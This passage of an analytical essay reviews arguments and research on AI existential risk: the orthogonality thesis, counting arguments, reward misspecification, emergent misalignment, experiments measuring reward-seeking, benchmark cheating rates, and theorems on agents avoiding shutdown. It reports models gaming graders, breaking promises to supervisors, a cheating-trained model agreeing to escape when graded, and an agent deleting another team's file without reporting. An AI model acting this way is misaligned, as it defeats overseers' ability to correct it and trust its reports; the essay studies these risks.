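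Dung's main reply is that even a strong form of internalism doesn't support the objection. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but don't care about it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist, only that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong, perhaps because they use moral words without fully meaning them. Likewise, if internalism is true, a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips has not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting".

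A system that can't make genuine moral judgements could still plan, invent and persuade better than anyone alive, and those abilities would make it dangerous. An internalist could answer that making such judgements is itself an intellectual ability, so the system isn't superintelligent, but this changes only what we call it. The objection would work only if a system couldn't acquire the dangerous abilities without also acquiring moral motivation, and internalism gives no reason to believe that.

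Other versions do propose such a link. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes Pearce's claim that pleasure and pain reveal what is really good and bad, so an advanced AI could learn the moral facts by examining its own experience. The argument requires an AI that feels pleasure and pain, and finding its own pain bad might not give such an AI any motive to prevent someone else's.

Dung also discusses Peter Railton's more cautious suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, systems would usually develop moral abilities as they became more intelligent, though exceptions would remain possible. Dung replies that moral ability isn't the same as moral motivation, since a paperclip maximiser could write the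 best ethics papers in the world and have no reason to act on them. But Dung seems to overlook that Railton's claim is about responding to ethical considerations, and someone who responds to another person's pain usually does more than describe it correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems learn to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations together.

Dung offers some evidence for the development reading. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they choose. Some systems trained on video games have become highly skilled at a pointless objective, collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung treats the reward as fixing the system's final goal, at least if "goal" means only a pattern in behaviour. He leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also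 produce the broad real-world abilities of a superintelligence, and whether his reasoning covers systems trained in other ways.

Even if the realist objection succeeded, people might not survive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A system that followed that morality would have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise that would leave people the Milky Way and convert the other galaxies.

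### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on one meaning of "intelligence" but object to how the risk argument uses it. As they reconstruct the argument, its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's existence does not follow.

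Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both premises. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. They see no reason why a superintelligent system wouldn't do this and change its goals as a result, as people sometimes do. If intelligence is only instrumental, the difficulty is explaining how the system becomes dangerous. A Go program is superhuman at Go but doesn't know there is a world beyond the board, so it threatens no one. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can realise all this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

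Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the agent could consider whether another goal would be better, but would reject the change. It would have to judge "better" by its present goal, because it has no other standard until that goal changes. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will usually carry on as before. Dung makes the same point about a footballer who wants his team to win, and who has a reason not to let that desire change because he might then end up playing for the other side.

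Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and promise 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser complies. It would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. In his view, all this reasoning, including the reflection on goals, is instrumental, so one meaning of "intelligence" is enough for both premises.

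This reply works well for an agent with one clear final goal. Häggström admits that it is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a goal and keep it stable, which a moral realist might deny. Another difficulty doesn't involve moral facts. People sometimes change their deepest commitments, and Häggström attributes this to confusion about what our final goals are, if we have any. AI systems that learn from human writing may be confused in the same way. If so, they might also revise their goals, though not necessarily for the better.

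The charge of ambiguity itself is easy to avoid, because the risk argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". Carlsmith's version lists the abilities that matter, and one can do the same here:

1. There is a real chance that developers will build AI systems that plan, do research and persuade people so well that nobody could control them.
2. If they do, there is a real chance that those systems will have goals incompatible with human survival, however well they understand ethics.
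3. So there is a real chance that developers will build AI systems that nobody could control and whose goals are incompatible with human survival.

The conclusion follows because the chance of both things happening is the first chance multiplied by the second. Müller and Cannon's worry about reflection then becomes an objection to the second premise, that systems able to think about ethics would tend to correct bad goals. They would need evidence that this happens, since Dung and Häggström have explained why it might not.

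The restatement also creates problems for the other side. The second premise is about systems that developers would actually build, which is the development reading, so showing that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist does not establish it. The conclusion may also be very weak, since two chances of 1% multiply to one in ten thousand. Häggström's estimate of roughly 10% over the next hundred years comes from a book-length case and not from this argument alone. Müller and Cannon end by conceding that they may be wrong and that the stakes justify more work. They also think that powerful AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

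### What the thesis contributes

The orthogonality thesis passes the independence test in the sense that its argument about planning does not depend on any measured trend. But it is an odd reason for concern because, as a commenter on *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* recalls, defenders first used it to rebut a reason for reassurance. This was the surprisingly popular view that smarter AI would necessarily be good because it would work out what was right. In a note to the online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that the paper would succeed if it made people argue for that view instead of assuming it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, still find an unspoken belief that better performance will bring better alignment.

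The orthogonality thesis gives people a reason to raise their estimate of AI risk only if they had thought superintelligence might guarantee good goals. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that any superintelligence would automatically be good, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it would not. The reader's overall estimate of catastrophe is 10%. If the reader rules out automatic goodness, the estimate rises to 20%.

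The thesis also can't be used to predict anything about a particular system. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that it allows for kind AIs as well as paperclip makers. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want: from its designers' aims and competence, from any human mind it was copied from, or from the instrumental goals that would serve almost any final goal. All three need information that the orthogonality thesis does not supply.

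The bare thesis fails the specificity test because it is about minds in general. Armstrong introduces it with human scientists, who have ranged from the humanitarian Einstein to Shirō Ishii, who directed lethal experiments on prisoners. We can learn from such cases, without studying AI, that brilliant people can be cruel.

The thesis might matter more for AI because human goals vary within narrow limits. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Evolution gave both of them, and Ishii too, an interest in food, safety and other people. These limits restrict what even very bad people want. Most would-be conquerors, for example, have wanted subjects to rule, not an empty planet. Bostrom argues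 that an artificial mind need not care about food, safety or other people for their own sake.

An AI's lack of a human body and history is also reassuring in some ways. Heylighen argues that living things fight to survive because natural selection eliminated those that didn't, and that language models have no such drive of their own. An AI without human sympathy might also lack human ambition, unless ambition helped it achieve another goal. Bostrom was also writing before developers began training general-purpose systems on enormous amounts of human text. If that training limits an AI's goals as much as biology limits a person's, orthogonality gives no more reason to worry about intelligent machines than about intelligent people.

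## From possible goals to likely goals: what training selects

Even if high intelligence can go with almost any goal, the case for AI risk still needs a premise about which goals AI systems are likely to have. If each face of a million-sided die stood for a goal, you couldn't work out the chance of rolling "paperclips" without knowing whether the die was loaded. Developers make some goals more likely than others when they choose training data, rewards and tests.

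### Counting the goals that fit

A counting argument tries to estimate the odds that a model has the intended goal, using very little information about training. Developers can see how a model behaves but not what its goal is, and many goals lead to the same behaviour. A model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get high scores will both give helpful answers as long as helpful answers earn high scores. Suppose 1,000 goals would produce perfect results in training and the developers intended only one. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the intended goal has a 0.1% chance. As *counting arguments in ai safety* states the general form of the argument, we should expect the more numerous outcome only if we have no strong reason to expect the rarer one.

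Carlsmith used an argument of this type in a 2023 report about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so there seem to be more possible schemers than possible models that behave well for benign reasons. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that training does not pick goals at random, and that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to handle new data. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten categories could label ten new photographs in ten billion ways, only one of which is completely right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would get about one photograph in ten right. Real networks do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

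Carlsmith's answer distinguishes a strict counting argument from a hazy one. The strict version, which he doesn't depend on, gives every possible goal the same probability. According to the hazy version, training could apparently produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some account of why it wouldn't. This avoids the mistake of assuming equal odds, but the number of possible goals now adds very little support. If someone thought of another 1,000 goals that a schemer might have, training would be just as likely to produce a schemer as before.

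A network's success with photographs doesn't show that training will find the intended goal either. New photographs usually resemble the ones used in training, and developers can check the labels. The dispute about goals concerns situations unlike training, where two goals that earned the same score lead to different actions. Success with photographs is weak evidence about which of those goals a network has learned.

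The behavioural selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is a more useful approach. In this model, the chance that an AI system ends up with a given motivation depends on how likely that motivation was before selection and how well it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Suppose an unintended goal starts out 10,000 times less likely than the intended one but gets slightly more reward, so that each training step raises its relative odds by 1%. After 1,000 steps, its odds have grown about 21,000-fold, making it about twice as likely as the intended goal. If both goals had received the same reward, the intended one would have stayed 10,000 times more likely. The number of possible goals matters much less here than whether training ever rewards an unintended goal more than the intended one.

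### When rewards and intentions come apart

Training rewards the wrong goal when developers specify a reward that doesn't match what they want, which researchers call reward misspecification. Thorstad describes a system meant to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go, so it learned to earn the reward by turning the brick on its end and dropping it, without stacking anything.

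In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn it. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Both systems learned goals closely connected to what the developers rewarded, rather than random ones, which supports Belrose and Pope's complaint about counting. The examples also show that a system can fail even when its goal is close to the intended one.

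At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score well with it. Because asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, the researchers used a large reward model instead of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, and checked how the large model scored the results.

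In one version of the experiment, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score from the small reward model. On average that score can only rise with n. The verdict of the large reward model rose at first and then fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual output. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

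| Answers to choose from | d | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the small reward model's score would see steady progress all the way down the table. Extending that trend would give the wrong forecast for answer quality, which is what the developer cares about. Someone who understood the mechanism would be less surprised by the decline. Any scoring system overrates some answers, and choosing the highest score out of thousands tends to pick those answers. This explains why the score becomes less reliable as optimisation continues, but not where quality peaks, which the researchers had to find by experiment. They also found that larger reward models with more data allowed better results before the decline, so developers can postpone the problem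 by measuring what they want more accurately.

### What models learn from human text

Language models have an advantage over the Lego system because they learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test drugs. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused, explaining that it would be trying to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad draws on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models' understanding of morality makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

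Thorstad also asks how misaligned a goal must be to threaten humanity's future. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that alone is no reason to fear for humanity. A threatening system would have to care so little about whether people are disempowered, or so much about something else, that it would accept their disempowerment to get what it wants. He argues that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to this, and that many of the best examples involve very simple systems.

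Grace (2022) makes a similar argument about small errors in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want left out boredom, for instance, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look much like a face, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People can forget a whole component when they write a description from memory, but a system that learns from many examples usually makes smaller mistakes. Small mistakes about values might be no worse than the differences between people's values.

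These are good objections to the older fear that programmers would write down a goal and forget something important. They are less convincing about whether a model will act on what it understands. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could recognise the decent answer, but a model that cared only about pleasing its examiner would have given the same reply. The gap between knowing what is right and doing it may be smaller in a language model than in a person, since the same network writes its moral advice and chooses its actions. But its size depends on training, and Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o can't measure it. Grace also makes an exception for a model that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want. Such a model's real values could be very far from the intended ones.

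### Goals that come in clusters

Grace's argument also assumes that a small error in training leads to a small error in values. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found a case in which it didn't. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model told a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

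A control experiment suggests why training a model to write insecure code can make it generally hostile. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same sort of code without becoming generally hostile, so the code alone was not enough to cause the hostility. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of person secretly sabotages a user's program, and that training made it behave more like that person. In another experiment, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds also expressed 19th-century opinions about women.

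If goals come in clusters like this, counting them one by one makes even less sense. Training might select among a fairly small number of characters already present in human writing. This could make both good and bad values easier to instil. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, a team at OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, cheating and related behaviour. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health.

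Developers can't always tell from a model's answers which cluster they are strengthening. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues on two identical models. One model read documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other read documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. The researchers then trained both models to express those preferences. The first model went on to take more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The researchers used this effect to teach models the reasons for good behaviour before showing them examples of it. They had not tested whether what the models learned persists under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning.

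A cluster of learned behaviors can also be limited to certain situations. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks but behaved as well as the ordinary model outside them. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

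This is less worrying than a model becoming cruel in general. But if a model's good conduct depends on its predictions about whether a task is graded and what the grader wants, testing may mainly show developers how it behaves in tests.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model's habits

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. When the definition of the trait stays fixed, the change in its average level over one training step is

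ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if the answers that become more likely tend to show more of the trait.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and 75% of those answers are right, compared with 25% of the rest. If a training step makes each right answer 20% more likely and each wrong answer 20% less likely, the share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 50% to 55%. The model becomes more likely to agree with the hint even though the reward depends only on being right.

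Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint, and across different runs the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is correct more often than a random guess, so a model that is bad at arithmetic does better in training by following it. The equation's estimates closely matched the change the researchers measured.

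A habit has to appear before training can reward it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that how often it does something can change dramatically. The report predicts these changes with an equation adapted from population genetics:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π)

In this equation, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, L is the logarithm of its odds, g is its advantage in reward over the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If g stays the same, L grows about 25 times faster for a behaviour in half of all attempts than for one in 1% of them. The odds of a goal that starts 10,000 times less likely than the intended one would barely change at first, so the steady 1% growth in the earlier example overstated how fast rare goals grow. Pretraining on human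 text therefore matters even when much reinforcement learning follows, because it determines which behaviours are common enough to spread.

In a toy mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model practises on 1,000 tasks from a single coding environment. It might learn to check a particular file, and training could reinforce that habit 1,000 times. If the tasks come from 100 environments instead, a habit that suits only one of them helps with about ten tasks, while a reward-seeking strategy of working out what the grader will check might help with all 1,000. With enough variety, that strategy can dominate even if it starts out rarer than the narrow habits.

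Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research checked the framework across several models and training methods. They want to use such measurements to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, and the argument about variety is well suited to such a test.

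That argument has a gap, because sincerely trying to do what the developers want also works across environments. More variety should therefore favour both motives over narrow habits. Which of the two training favours depends partly on which is more common at the start and partly on the tasks where they lead to different actions. If a grader accepts a cheat that its developers would reject, the reward-seeker scores higher. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore treats reward-seeking as far from certain. Developers could fix the faulty graders or use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed. Taking the shortcut is then following instructions, so the reward no longer favours a model that ignores what its developers want.

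### A direct test of reward-seeking

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They did not just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer the evaluators seemed to want.

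The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy wrote more code in the style it associated with the grader, the model was favoring the grader's preferences over those of users. The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

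They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as between users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

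In another experiment the documents were about honesty. The model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

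Whether the late version kept its promise depended largely on what it believed would score well, and its written reasoning often made that choice explicit. A model that cared only about finishing tasks would have broken the promise often whatever it had read, while one that cared firmly about honesty would rarely have done so. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early one, so a developer with a good grader might have thought that training was making the model more trustworthy. More varied training may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets full marks on the new tasks too.

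Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Training it to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. They could not rule out every effect of the invented documents, and the o3 versions they tested were not the ones OpenAI released. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that please the grader to protect some other aim. The results show that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks the grader wants, but they don't show what, if anything, the model wants in the long run.

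### Cheating in current models

The latest models differ greatly in how often they exploit a faulty check. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker gives AI agents ordinary tasks that they could complete by cheating and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

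The table combines a figure from the tracker with others from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
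| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. This suggests that developers' training choices matter a great deal, though Gray Swan compared finished products, which also differ in size and ability. The two Google models' cheating rates differ almost eightfold, so the developer alone doesn't explain the results. An older comparison of 13 models, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, also found rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

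Even GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would matter for an agent that works all day. If an agent had 100 such opportunities to cheat each day and took each with a probability of 0.8%, it would cheat at least once on about 55% of days. A low cheating rate is also only a test score, and it doesn't show why a model rarely cheats. The model might have learned to do tasks honestly, or it might expect graders to catch it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model could still recognise the general type of test. Højmark's method could help tell the two explanations apart if researchers applied it to current models.

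### A structural expectation and an observed tendency

If "goal" means only a consistent pattern in what a system works towards, undesired goals are both expected from how training works and observed in practice. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so where the reward differs from what the developers intended, it pushes the system towards the reward. This reasoning doesn't depend on benchmark trends, so the premise passes the independence test. But it supports a conclusion only about the direction of the push. Whether the system ends up pursuing the reward over the intention depends on how often the two differ and on what the model learned beforehand. The outcome can vary widely, with measurements ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%.

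The specificity test is harder to pass, because people also pursue a measure in place of its purpose. Schools teach to the test, and sales staff chase bonuses at their customers' expense. AI training differs in degree, because it can change a system's dispositions directly, over far more graded attempts than any employee makes, and every copy of the system inherits the result.

None of this shows that training produces goals as bad as Thorstad's argument requires. A model that cheats on a coding test has put its score ahead of the user's wishes, but this does not show that it would disempower humanity to get a higher score. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in the limit, a reward-seeking model might try to seize control of the process that rewards it. Whether it would have good reason to do so depends on how much more reward it could expect with that control.

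## Instrumental convergence as mathematics: theorems about power

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that control is useful for almost any goal. Several researchers have since tried to turn that argument into theorems, and others have used mathematics to show where it fails. In the theorems, power means the ability to bring about many different outcomes, so they support conclusions about human disempowerment only with further premises about what the agent wants.

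### Power as average achievable value

The best-known results come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses a standard model from reinforcement learning called a Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects on each visit. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, from almost nothing when γ is near 0 to almost as much as immediate rewards when γ is near 1. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

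The power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions, if it acted optimally for each one:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward of s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, and E means the average over reward functions.

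Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). This average is the agent's power, so an agent with 99 states to choose from has a power of 0.99.

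These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If only the shutdown state ever carried a reward, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on guessing which rewards are likely, so they considered every relabelling of an arbitrary reward function, meaning every way of assigning the same numbers to different states. They say one action is at least as good as another for "most" reward functions if, whichever function you start from, at least as many relabellings favour the first action as favour the second.

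A small example shows why the action with more options is best under at least as many relabellings of the rewards. Going left leads to one end state, and going right leads to a choice of two. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three rewards are 5, 3 and 1. If the left state has the 5, the agent goes left. Swapping that 5 with the reward of a state on the right gives a relabelling for which the agent goes right, so every relabelling that favours left has a partner that favours right. Of the six ways to assign the three rewards, left is best in two and right is best in four.

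Turner and colleagues proved a general version for any discount rate. If the possibilities that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, differing only in their labels, and the agent can reach each set of states only through the corresponding action, then the first action is at least as good for most reward functions. Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues proved another theorem, with looser conditions, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only the states in which they finally settle matter.

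### Why shutdown is rarely the best end state

Suppose such an agent can settle in any of 100 end states, one of which is shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is then best in 1 case in 100. In the other 99, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, although nobody gave it a goal of surviving. The published theorem covers many more environments, but in general it guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is at least as good for most relabellings. Turner and colleagues applied it to Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. If moving left means being eaten by a ghost, that move leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of ways to carry on. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, including those unrelated to the game's real score.

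The result also depends on how much the agent values future rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward at the next state. If rewards are also random, it is no more likely to choose a state that leads to a hundred others than a dead end.

In some environments, most agents would take the option with less power. Turner and colleagues describe one in which going north gives access to three places to settle and going north-east gives access to two of those three. North has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but north-east is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because going north is a detour whenever the best place is one of the two that both routes reach. The theorems apply most naturally at forks where the agent can't turn back, which is one reason they suit the case of shutdown.

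In their discussion, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results and conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking agents would disempower others, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the same counting can also be used to predict harmless behavior. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 300 states and the rest of the environment still has 99 end states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 300 of 399 cases, or about 75%. By the reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents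 would go to Dreamland and stay there.

Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorem has two possible answers, each with a problem. The defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling their agents about it. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and so would value all 300 states about equally. That seems right, but it means the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent would do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

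If the agent gives all 300 Dreamland states the same reward, they count as a single outcome, and the count returns to 1 in 100. The count should therefore include only outcomes that differ in ways that matter to the agent's goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, cure patients or earn profits, outcomes in the outside world differ greatly, while one sheep is as good as the next. This makes it plausible that most goals people would give an AI system are better served outside Dreamland. But the theorem doesn't establish which goals people would give AI systems, so the defender has to support that assumption separately.

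### What relabelled values show about a trained agent

Thorstad's other objection concerns the relabelling itself. An agent acts on the values it has, and how it would act if the same numbers were assigned differently is irrelevant. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who prefers robbery. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, there are 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. This doesn't mean that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the percentage without making him any more likely to become one.

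The count predicts behaviour only if the agent could easily have had the relabelled values. Thorstad points out that the model doesn't describe how agents acquire their values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that designers are more likely to specify some relabellings than others, and that they usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

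The count is better understood as a starting estimate, which information about training can easily outweigh. If, in the example with 100 end states, training makes a goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of the alternatives, the chance that the agent accepts shutdown is w/(w + 99). It reaches 50% when w is 99, and 99% when w is about 9,800. Training can shift the odds that far if it keeps rewarding one goal slightly more than another. It could also shift them the other way, if agents that avoid interruption finish more tasks and earn more reward.

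Two later papers were attempts to bring the theorems closer to real systems. The original results cover only optimal agents, and hardly any trained system is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that an agent need not be optimal as long as changing its goal can redirect its choices. This holds for any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. For example, suppose an agent is too limited to compare all 100 end states, so it looks at five chosen at random and takes the best. Shutdown has a 5% chance of being among the five and a one in five chance of being the best of them, so the agent again chooses it with a probability of 1 in 100. The result answers the objection that real agents are imperfect, but not Thorstad's objection, because it still relies on counting relabelled goals.

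Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered every reward function for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end and ignored it.

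Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either accept shutdown or carry on. Training does not determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. They compare the shutdown state, which gives its reward once, with a state the agent can keep returning to, which gives its reward on every visit. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, the other state is worth 4 a visit, and all future visits together count as two visits after discounting. Carrying on is then worth 8, so the agent accepts shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 4 and carrying on is worth 20, so the agent avoids shutdown.

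If there are n such states to return to, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favour avoiding it. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. When n is 99, that is at least 99%.

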